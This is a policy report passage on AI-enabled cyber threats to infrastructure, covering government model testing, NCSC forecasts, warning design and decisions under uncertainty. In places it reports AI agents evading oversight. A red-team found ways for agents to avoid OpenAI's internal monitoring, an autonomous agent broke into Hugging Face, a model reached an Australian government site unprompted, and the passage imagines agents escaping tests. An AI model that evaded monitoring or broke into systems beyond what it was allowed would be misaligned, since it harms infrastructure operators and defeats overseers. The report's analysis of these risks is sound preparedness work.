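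OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

An earlier exercise at OpenAI shows what such access can reveal. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned something that a test of the finished model could not have uncovered, which is that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. The report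 described the system as of 21 July but came out on 22 October.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the same authority, because bank examiners act for a government with legal powers, while METR is a private organisation working under an agreement with the company. A ministry may therefore learn only what METR publishes. To protect infrastructure, governments need an agreed exception that lets evaluators alert them to an urgent danger immediately, without waiting for redactions.

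### Intelligence work

American agreements and laws don't give officials early access to models that Chinese companies are still training. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the White House framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. Intelligence agencies can fill part of this gap. In September, for example, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a warning about distillation.

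Knowing how a company trains its models is not enough to predict what its next model will do. Spies may learn about chip purchases, internal test scores or a planned release date, but they can rarely run the model themselves. They may also be unable to share what they learn with operators, because a specific warning could expose the source.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without spying or getting the developer's permission, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But by then criminals can download the model too, so the tests measure a danger that already exists.

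### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some tests are worth keeping secret because models are less likely to have memorised them. If developers know the questions, they can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, was partly due to remembered material. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the testers had given it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

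Detailed results can also help attackers, especially if they describe an unrepaired flaw. Companies have commercial secrets to protect as well. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about their models' design and training data, and they would be less willing to answer if rivals might see the replies.

The people who have to repair the equipment may not see the government's assessments. Executive Order 14409 allows agencies to share them with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that provision does not mention infrastructure operators. Some operators will get models as trusted partners, and others will receive repairs through the clearinghouse. A small water company might get neither and never hear that the NSA had found a model able to break into networks like its own.

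Officials can avoid much of this conflict by treating test questions, results and procedures differently. They can keep the questions and the details of unrepaired flaws secret but tell operators which kinds of system a model defeated, how reliably it did so and which defences stopped it. Sharing these results doesn't require revealing how the attack worked.

The case for hiding the procedure itself is much weaker. A description of who reviews a model, and when, does not help anyone attack a power station. Withholding it also discourages participation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, partly because secrecy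 favours the large companies that have seen it.

### Internal use and later versions

The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 is tied to a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use might never be reviewed. Yet an internal research model was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face. Staff may also use a powerful model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the time horizon at the frontier would grow by more than half during three months of internal use.

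The framework may add to this delay. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Testing a late version gives more accurate results, because training and safeguards can change a model a good deal, but it leaves less time to prepare than testing an early one. It would be better to test both, with a quick check when a company starts using a model internally and a full review shortly before release.

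Results can also go out of date when a developer updates a model, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI updated Astra's system card several times in September, partly to correct a set of health results and partly to add "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A review of Astra in August might not show what these agents could do when left running for weeks.

A testing agreement should list the events that require a company to notify the government again. Sensible triggers include the start of internal use, a test score above an agreed level, a major update, and a new product that lets the model work for longer or with more tools. The company would have to report each event within days, even if it had no plans to release anything.

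## Writing warnings that infrastructure operators can use

A water company needs to know whether someone is likely to attack equipment like its own, when that might happen and what to do first. It can do little with the news that a model has passed AISI's hardest test. To answer the first two questions, analysts combine test results with intelligence about attackers in a threat assessment. A good warning then turns the assessment into instructions for particular operators.

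### From a test result to a threat assessment

AISI's measurements show what a model can do. Analysts also have to ask who could get the model, who would want to use it against infrastructure, and how exposed the targets are. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources.

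Intelligence can reveal intentions that no test of a model would show. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had worked. The attack is evidence that Russia is willing to target a power grid, whether or not AI was involved.

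In a made-up example, analysts estimate a 90 per cent chance that a criminal gang will get a capable model within a year. If it does, there is a 70 per cent chance that it will attack an operator in a certain sector, and a 50 per cent chance that the attack will stop a service. Multiplying the three gives about a 32 per cent chance that the gang succeeds. If five such gangs act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 85 per cent.

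The risk to each operator is much smaller. On average, the five gangs would stop about 1.6 services, so if the sector has 400 equally exposed operators, each has about a 0.4 per cent chance of having its service stopped. A minister and a company director could therefore read the same assessment and reasonably disagree about how urgent it is. A warning should specify whether its probability applies to the whole sector or to a single company.

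### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts use a fixed set of terms for probability, so that "likely" means the same thing in every assessment. The terms come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across government.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
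| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Readers who don't know the yardstick can easily take "realistic possibility" to mean a small risk, when it means nearly an even chance.

Probability is also different from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. An analyst might call an attack "likely" because of several reliable reports, or because of one old report and a guess. The first judgement should be less likely to change when new evidence arrives. The NCSC's assessments of 2024 and 2025 give probabilities but no confidence levels.

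Probability terms often change when other people repeat them. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in June 2026 that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028. RUSI reported the judgement as "likely", which lowers the probability from 80–90 per cent to 55–75 per cent.

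In November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. Headlines made this sound more certain or more immediate. The NCSC's own headline, on *Cyber chief*, left out the probability and said that the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline on Poireault's (2026) *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* called the threat "imminent".

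The date is unclear too. "By 2028" could mean by the start of that year, which is 14 months after the announcement, or by the end of it, which is 26 months after. A company that needs 20 months to replace its remote-access system would finish in time only if the warning meant the end of the year.

### Three assessments and their record

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI affects cyberattacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The table compares the main judgements of these two with those the NCSC published in November 2026, some of which come from its annual review.

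| Subject | January 2024 (to 2025) | May 2025 (to 2027) | November 2026 (to 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Almost certain to increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain to make intrusions more effective, and attacks more frequent and intense | Highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency |
| Who benefits | Highly likely that only well-resourced attackers will make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely that AI tools will reach more states and criminals | Highly likely that China, Russia and other states will use AI routinely |
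| New kinds of attack | The threat comes from improving existing techniques (no probability term) | Highly likely that attackers will improve existing techniques instead of creating new ones | More likely to scale up existing techniques than to find new flaws |
| Automation | More advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely | No comparable judgement in the annual review's main findings |
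| Infrastructure | No separate judgement | Realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences do not improve fast enough | Highly likely that a ransomware attack will use AI-powered malware |

#### The 2024 assessment

The NCSC's first assessment was broadly right about how attackers would use AI. The NCSC expected AI to help most with researching targets and deceiving people, and little with lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network). By May 2025, it judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI to research targets, deceive staff, write simple malware and sort stolen data. The NCSC is judging its own forecast here, but its view fits AISI's finding that models could rarely complete even apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023.

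The forecast about lateral movement did not stay useful for long. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could spread across a simulated company network. The NCSC had said that its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI and advised keeping that assumption under review. An operator that used the 2024 forecast to set a five-year security budget should have checked the forecast again well before 2026.

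Incident counts cannot confirm the NCSC's judgement that AI increased the volume and impact of attacks. Constantin reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026. It counted 204 in its previous annual review and 89 in the one before. These totals include attacks with and without AI and depend on what victims report. To test its judgement, the NCSC would need to record how often investigators find signs of AI use.

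#### The 2025 assessment

The second assessment called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027 and said skilled people would need to stay involved. Fourteen months later, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

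The claim that skilled people would have to stay involved was wrong for at least some real break-ins. Someone could still defend the judgement by arguing that these intrusions were not "advanced", a word the NCSC did not define. A single miss doesn't discredit the NCSC's method, because events with a 25 to 35 per cent probability should happen about three times in ten. In the same assessment, the NCSC correctly judged technical surprise to be "likely".

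The NCSC was also right that AI tools would spread. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. But nobody can check the NCSC's judgement that critical systems might become "more vulnerable", because it did not say how it would measure vulnerability.

The assessments also come too far apart. The NCSC published the third one 18 months after the second. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the leading models' time horizon would grow about fourteenfold over that period. A short update after each major test result would be more useful to operators than a long report every 18 months. The NCSC did publish a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in December 2026, only a month after its annual review.

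Repeating at least one judgement word for word would also make the assessments easier to compare. The NCSC described the overall effect of AI as "almost certain" in 2025 and "highly likely" in 2026, but it also changed the claim, so the change in term doesn't mean that it had become less worried.

### Old techniques and new flaws

ABC News reports in *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) that the NCSC judged in its 2026 report that attackers were more likely to use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. Real attacks mostly support this. Constantin reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services.

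AI's record of finding flaws, including the two previously unknown ones that GPT-6 Astra exploited in testing, seems to count against the judgement. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in Linux, a widely used operating system.

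Distinguishing new flaws from new techniques resolves much of the conflict. Breaking into a web server through a programming error is an old technique, even if nobody knew about that error until yesterday. Researchers and software companies have also found and repaired many of the new flaws. As of November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

The judgement is therefore a fair description of recent attacks, but operators could draw the wrong lesson from it. A hospital that promptly installs every update is well protected against known flaws. No update exists for a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so the hospital also needs to limit what an intruder can reach and practise working without its computers. Operators also can't tell from the comparison with existing techniques how likely new flaws are, since both could be highly likely.

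NCSC officials have also given different impressions of whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. In September, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. The November review said the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can change them. Both can be true, because the review made that advantage depend on investment and disciplined use of AI. A small water company that can't afford either should plan for attackers to benefit more, as Chismon argued.

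### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning about frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the agencies' leaders had come to expect a greater risk to cyber security. They wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years".

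The agencies asked governments and businesses to act before the threat arrived and to prepare to withstand attacks. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that they described cyber risk as a matter for an organisation's leaders as well as its technical staff. This is important for infrastructure because an engineer usually cannot approve a new control system or shut down a plant to install one.

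The timescale was the most important change. The NCSC's earlier assessments had covered about the next two years, whereas the joint warning said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Such joint statements are also rare. Agreement among five countries makes it harder for a company to dismiss the danger as one agency's opinion. However, the five share intelligence, so they may also share mistakes.

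By September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. It is too early to call the warning a false alarm. Faster fixes may have prevented some attacks, attackers may need longer to use the new models, or investigators may not have recognised AI's role. Because the warning's timeframe was only "months", there is also no date on which anyone could say it had failed.

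### What a usable warning contains

A general statement can persuade a board to spend money, but a plant engineer needs something more specific. ABC News quotes GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler as saying, "We need every organization in the U.K. to take action now." The NCSC added basic advice, such as updating devices, limiting administrator access and backing up important data. The table shows an invented warning that adapts her appeal for one sector.

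| Element | Rewritten warning |
|---|---|
| Sector | Water companies whose pump controls connect to the public internet |
| Date range | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Probability and confidence | Criminals are likely (55–75 per cent) to use AI to try to break into at least one of these companies. Confidence is moderate, because models can do this in tests but investigators have confirmed few real cases. |
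| Action | Disconnect the controls from the public internet. Where staff need remote access, replace default passwords and require a second login check. |
| Owner | The operations director of each company, who confirms completion to the regulator by 31 January 2027 |

Naming the sector lets operators in other sectors, such as banks or airports, ignore the warning. The end date forces the agency to renew, change or withdraw the warning. Naming an owner is especially important where responsibility is split. For example, a security manager may have no authority over the pumps, and a contractor may control the remote connection.

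A warning should recommend action that makes sense even if the forecast is wrong. In October 2026, attackers turned up the temperature of refrigeration units in French supermarkets. Horne said that the units were outdated, connected directly to the internet and protected only by default passwords, and that the attack did not use AI. A company that fixed such weaknesses because of an AI warning would also be safer from ordinary criminals.

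An agency can be more specific still if it knows who has the vulnerable equipment. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected break-in. Its staff worked through the night to contact British organisations with the vulnerable refrigeration technology, and it sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about the PHP flaws. But an agency can contact only the owners it can identify. Britain is spending £70 million on a new centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the wider economy, which could help to identify more owners.

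### False alarms and warning fatigue

Even an agency that judges risk accurately will warn of some attacks that do not happen. If it issues 20 separate warnings that each describe an attack as "likely", it should expect between five and nine of the attacks not to happen. If all 20 happened, the agency was probably understating the danger. Operators need to hear this in advance, or they may treat every attack that doesn't happen as proof of incompetence.

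A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If every supermarket changes its default passwords and no more freezers thaw, managers may conclude that they wasted their time. To check whether the danger was real, the agency can look for a surge in failed attempts to log in with the old passwords, as well as for successful attacks.

Operators can tire of even accurate warnings. Between June and December 2026, British operators received the Five Eyes warning, Horne's June lecture, Chismon's post, the annual review and the December blog post. All five said that AI was making cyberattacks more dangerous. An operator who had already acted on the first warning needed to know what had changed since.

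Each new warning should therefore begin with what has changed, for example "the July advice still applies, but now include backup servers". Agencies can also reserve their most urgent label for warnings that require action within days. In November, Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. This sounded urgent but did not use a term from the yardstick, so operators could not tell whether he meant a 40 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance.

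An agency could check whether its warnings work by publishing a yearly list of them. For each warning, the list would give the probability the agency assigned, what happened, and how many operators took the recommended action. The number of operators who acted matters most for protection, because even an accurate forecast can't prevent harm unless someone acts on it.

### What to say without helping attackers

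The details that make a warning useful can also help attackers or expose a source, but some details carry little risk. For example, criminals already know that old equipment with default passwords is easy to attack, so repeating this in a warning hardly helps them.

When some details are risky to publish, agencies can issue a warning in two versions. The public version would name the type of equipment and the protective action. Operators who have that equipment would also get the model number and the signs of an attack, through a channel that checks their identity. The private version should still leave out working attack code, because most operators do not need it and some copies will probably leak.

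Officials can publish secret intelligence if they remove the details that identify its source. Tech Monitor quotes the British minister Pat McFadden describing the May 2025 assessment as declassified intelligence. It contained judgements and probabilities but did not identify informants or intercepted messages. Delaying a warning is also risky, so an agency that needs three weeks to declassify a report could send the recommended action on the first day and the reasons later.

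### Warnings between countries

The first sign of danger may appear in another country. After the refrigeration attacks in France, shops elsewhere in Europe needed to know which equipment the attackers had used. AI incidents can also cross borders without anyone intending it. In one case, an OpenAI model accessed an Australian government website months before Australian authorities heard about it.

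Two agreements from autumn 2026 could speed up such alerts. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after a September summit, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel would be most valuable after an accident. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate US government attack. The United States could use the channel to explain within hours what had happened and how to stop the agent.

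A government could also use the channel to pass off a real attack as an accident. An alert should therefore include evidence that the other side can check, such as the internet addresses the agent used and when it was active. Neither country is likely to use the channel to reveal a new offensive capability to its rival.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines, so a company could take three months to report an incident and still argue that it had kept its promise. The signatories could adopt the 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act and require companies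 to notify the country where the harm occurred as well as their own government.

Both agreements cover incidents, so an alert may come only after a model has done damage. The Five Eyes agencies can warn one another about a capability before anyone misuses it, but most countries are outside that alliance. Those countries can read the results AISI publishes, though they have to work out for themselves which of their operators use the kinds of system the models defeated.

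## Deciding to act while the evidence is incomplete

Even after a clear warning, a minister must decide whether to pay for protection, usually before anyone can prove that the danger is real. The decision depends on what the protection costs, how much harm it would prevent, how likely that harm is and how long the protection takes to put in place.

### When a protective measure pays

Suppose a government can spend £50 million on separating water companies' pump controls from their office networks. A successful attack would cost the country £2 billion, and the measure would cut that loss by 30 per cent, saving £600 million. The measure pays if

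p × £600 million > £50 million

where p is the probability of the attack while the protection is in place. The break-even point is 8.3 per cent. If one analyst puts the probability at 15 per cent and another at 40, they can stop arguing, because both estimates justify the spending.

The engineers' estimate matters as much as the analysts'. If the measure cut the loss by only 10 per cent, the break-even probability would rise to 25 per cent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that officials underuse forecasts partly because they can judge little from a 20 per cent chance of an event about whether a particular action would change it.

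To account for timing, suppose the measure takes two years to complete and the companies will replace the pumps after five years anyway, so the protection is useful only in years three to five. Experts think AI is as likely as not to make this attack practical. The chance of an attack is 8% each year if it does and zero if it doesn't. The table shows the net gain from four choices, assuming that one more year of evidence would settle whether AI will make the attack practical.

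| Choice | If the attack is practical | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | Gain £94 million | Lose £50 million | Gain £22 million |
| Wait one year, then build only if needed | Gain £46 million | £0 | Gain £23 million |
| Wait two years | £0, because building no longer pays | £0 | £0 |
| Spend £5 million of the budget on design now, and the rest after a year only if needed | Gain £94 million | Lose £5 million | Gain £44.5 million |

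Waiting a year looks slightly better than starting now, but only because this example assumes perfect evidence. If the evidence were right 80 per cent of the time, the average gain from waiting would fall to about £13 million. It would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time for waiting to match starting now. After two years, even proof that the attack was practical would come too late, because the measure would then protect the pumps for only one year, a benefit worth £48 million.

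The best choice is to start the slow, inexpensive work at once. Surveys, designs and permits often take months but cost little compared with construction, and a government that already has them can delay the decision to build without delaying the finish date. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, likewise calls waiting "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because effective protections take time to develop.

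### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Governments often get their probabilities from a risk register. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is a classified list of the most serious dangers to the country, and the National Risk Register is its public version. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

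According to a description of its rules published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the NSRA includes a risk only if there is a credible possibility of it happening within two years. In general, that means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, officials can instead rely on credible evidence that someone has the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable.

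The two-year horizon drew strong criticism after Covid-19. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) quotes the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, who told a committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Britain now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but still two years ahead for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because those threats change more quickly.

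That is a sensible reason to limit a forecast, but it makes the forecast a poor basis for deciding on protections that take a long time to put in place. In the water example, engineers would finish the work just as the two-year period ended, so the likelihood in the register would not cover any of the years when the measure was working.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the likelihood floor also excludes new AI risks, but the floor is probably not the main obstacle to including them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 areas of AI risk. In 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 10 per cent or more within five years. Spread over five years, 10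 per cent is about 2,000 times the floor. These estimates are opinions about events without precedent, but they would have to be too high by at least that factor for the risks to fall below the floor.

The bigger obstacle is the demand for evidence. Officials can set a risk aside for later review if there is "not enough evidence to be able to assess it", which is true of many new AI risks. Britain also classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security or prosperity, and departments must show how it worsens sudden emergencies. The risk register therefore has a place for an AI-assisted attack on a water company, under an entry for cyberattacks on water infrastructure added in 2026. A model that breaks into a pumping station without a human attacker fits less well.

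Even a risk on the register may have a likelihood estimate too vague to use. The House of Lords committee found that estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A risk with a probability between 0.6 and 6 per cent, for example, could belong in any of three of the register's five bands. One of those bands runs from 5 to 25 per cent, so a minister who knew that an attack belonged in it still would not know whether its probability exceeded the 8.3 per cent that justifies the water measure.

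The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), recommends putting less emphasis on likelihood, considering several scenarios for each risk and reviewing fast-changing risks more often. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials now update the NSRA continually and are considering multiple scenarios, with changes to the method due from 2027.

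### Setting a trigger

A trigger needs no estimate of probability. AI companies already use triggers in their safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues call these if-then commitments. A government can set its own trigger in five steps:

1. Choose the protective action and find out how long it takes.
2. Decide what level of AI capability would make the threat serious.
3. Work backwards from that level, using the recent rate of progress, to find where models will be when the work has to start.
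4. Name the test, the computing budget and the organisation that will run it.
5. Agree on the money, the legal power and the official who will give the order.

The third step needs a large margin. Suppose that in September 2025 a government had a protective measure that would take nine months to put in place, and judged an eight-hour time horizon to be dangerous. At AISI's later estimate of the doubling time, nine months is about two doublings, so the trigger would have been a two-hour horizon. But models went from a 16-minute horizon to solving AISI's eight-hour tasks in eight months, so even with a trigger at 16 minutes, the measure would have been a month late. It might still have been ready before criminals got the capability from open-weight models, which took time to catch up, but not before a state that got it early.

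Officials must also be able to tell when the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research. A public institute could test whether AI systems can complete such projects. AI companies are best placed to measure how much AI research is automated, so a government would need an agreement requiring them to report it.

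Some triggers for action do not require a score. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents with eight questions, such as whether AI was a cause and whether containment requires other countries' help. The answers determine whether to escalate the incident internationally, send an alert or take no international action. Theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control leads to escalation even if nobody has confirmed any harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met that test.

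#### Disputes over thresholds

People can disagree about where a threshold should be and whether a model has crossed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading companies' rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm the model would cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Claude Mythos Preview triggered no safeguards under it, even though GPT-5.5, which scored lower, triggered safeguards under OpenAI's policy. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, but a government could not have relied on the policy to make it do so.

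Outsiders often cannot check a company's claim because many of the tests are private. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers also measure added risk against different baselines. A model may look harmless compared with rival models already on sale but dangerous compared with a world without AI.

Anterola and colleagues propose converting every cyber threshold into expected harm per year:

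expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals attack a sector 1,000 times a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause £5 million of damage with each success, or £100 million a year. With a new model, they attack 1,500 times and succeed 3 per cent of the time, which raises the annual damage by £125 million to £225 million. The method then adjusts the increase for how the developer releases the model. Public access leaves it at £125 million. If limited access carries a fifth of the risk of public access, the increase is £25 million, and if open weights carry twice the risk, it is £250 million. The public and open-weight releases would therefore exceed a threshold of £100 million, but the limited release would not.

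This makes disagreements easier to locate but does not resolve them. Anterola and colleagues chose their figures for illustration, and the starting point is uncertain. They cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to set a number.

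A government can limit the delay by deciding in advance how to settle disputes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining capability tests with analysis of attackers and likely impact. An independent panel could review that evidence within a week, and the first, cheapest step could begin unless the panel ruled that the model was clearly below the threshold. The government would then risk paying for a small, unneeded design contract rather than losing years of protection.

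Company triggers cannot replace public ones because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a developer's threshold commits only the developer. It might oblige OpenAI to restrict a model, but it does not give a water regulator the money or authority to disconnect pumps.

### Preparing for more than one scenario

A trigger works only if the agreed action suits the crisis that occurs. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials had correctly identified a pandemic as a leading danger, but they made the mistake of preparing mainly for flu. The former minister Sir Oliver Letwin told the House of Lords committee that the government had paid "monomaniacal attention" to pandemic flu. In 2017, the government had projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

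People with Covid-19 could infect others without having symptoms, which Britain's influenza plans did not anticipate. Isolating people who felt ill could not stop that kind of spread, so Britain needed to test on a large scale. It lacked the capacity and stopped community testing in March 2020. It has since widened its planning to cover five routes of transmission.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A power company might prepare for ransomware, which it would notice when the attacker demanded money, but have no way to detect an intruder who quietly changes its safety settings. Independent sensors and practice at running equipment by hand would help in both cases.

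Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for finding such measures. Their August 2026 paper applies capability-based planning, which defence planners have long used, to AI emergencies. "Capabilities" here refers to what a government can do rather than to the abilities of AI models.

#### Scenarios, ratings and decision rules

The method starts with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations. In the cyber class, the features are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. One combination would cover criminal gangs using downloaded models to attack hospitals automatically, and another would cover a single company's model escaping from a test by accident.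 The researchers aimed to cover very different crises, including unlikely ones.

Each government capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "infrastructure". For every scenario, the researchers ask three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

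For example, an order to disconnect water companies' remote access would clearly be needed during the attack by criminal gangs, but a government without the legal power could not issue it in time. The order might be highly effective, but it could have significant side effects if engineers then had to visit every site.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it values:

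| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps, and has no substitute |
| Worst case | Helps, has no substitute and applies to a threat to human survival |

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If that result held up, ministers could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. Coordination is useful in many crises but seldom ends one by itself, so the results were different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met that rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed AI system met it in 32 per cent, the highest share.

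The researchers judged that 12 of the capabilities they rated generally need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities at once, so a government missing any one could fail. In the cyber scenarios, officials could improvise more often because existing institutions already do some of the work.

These findings are very provisional. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the research team did the rating itself. It had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, so the worst-case rule provides little information about the threat that matters most to infrastructure. The choice of scenarios can also distort the results. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list towards terrorist threats.

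The method also does not show when to invest, so a ministry could combine it with the other two approaches. It could use a broad set of scenarios to decide which abilities it needs, triggers to decide when to invest in the expensive ones, and the risk register to check whether it is neglecting more ordinary dangers.

### When success looks like a false alarm

Successful protection, like a successful warning, can look like a waste of money. This is the preparedness paradox, and the Year 2000 computer problem is its best-known example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing them, and few serious failures occurred when the date arrived.

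Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea started late or spent much less and also had few serious problems, as did many small businesses that had done almost nothing. If the danger had been as great as the warnings implied, unprepared organisations should have suffered far more than prepared ones.

However, engineers found real faults in important systems during testing and repaired them before the deadline. Some faults they missed did harm. A date error in a British hospital's software gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Countries that spent little also benefited from repairs that international software suppliers had already made.

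The evidence suggests that the repairs prevented serious failures in some systems, and that organisations spent too much on others. Where a failure would have been cheap and easy to reverse, they could have waited for it to happen and then fixed it. Waiting is riskier against attackers than against date errors, because a criminal with an AI model can search for the one water company that decided to wait.

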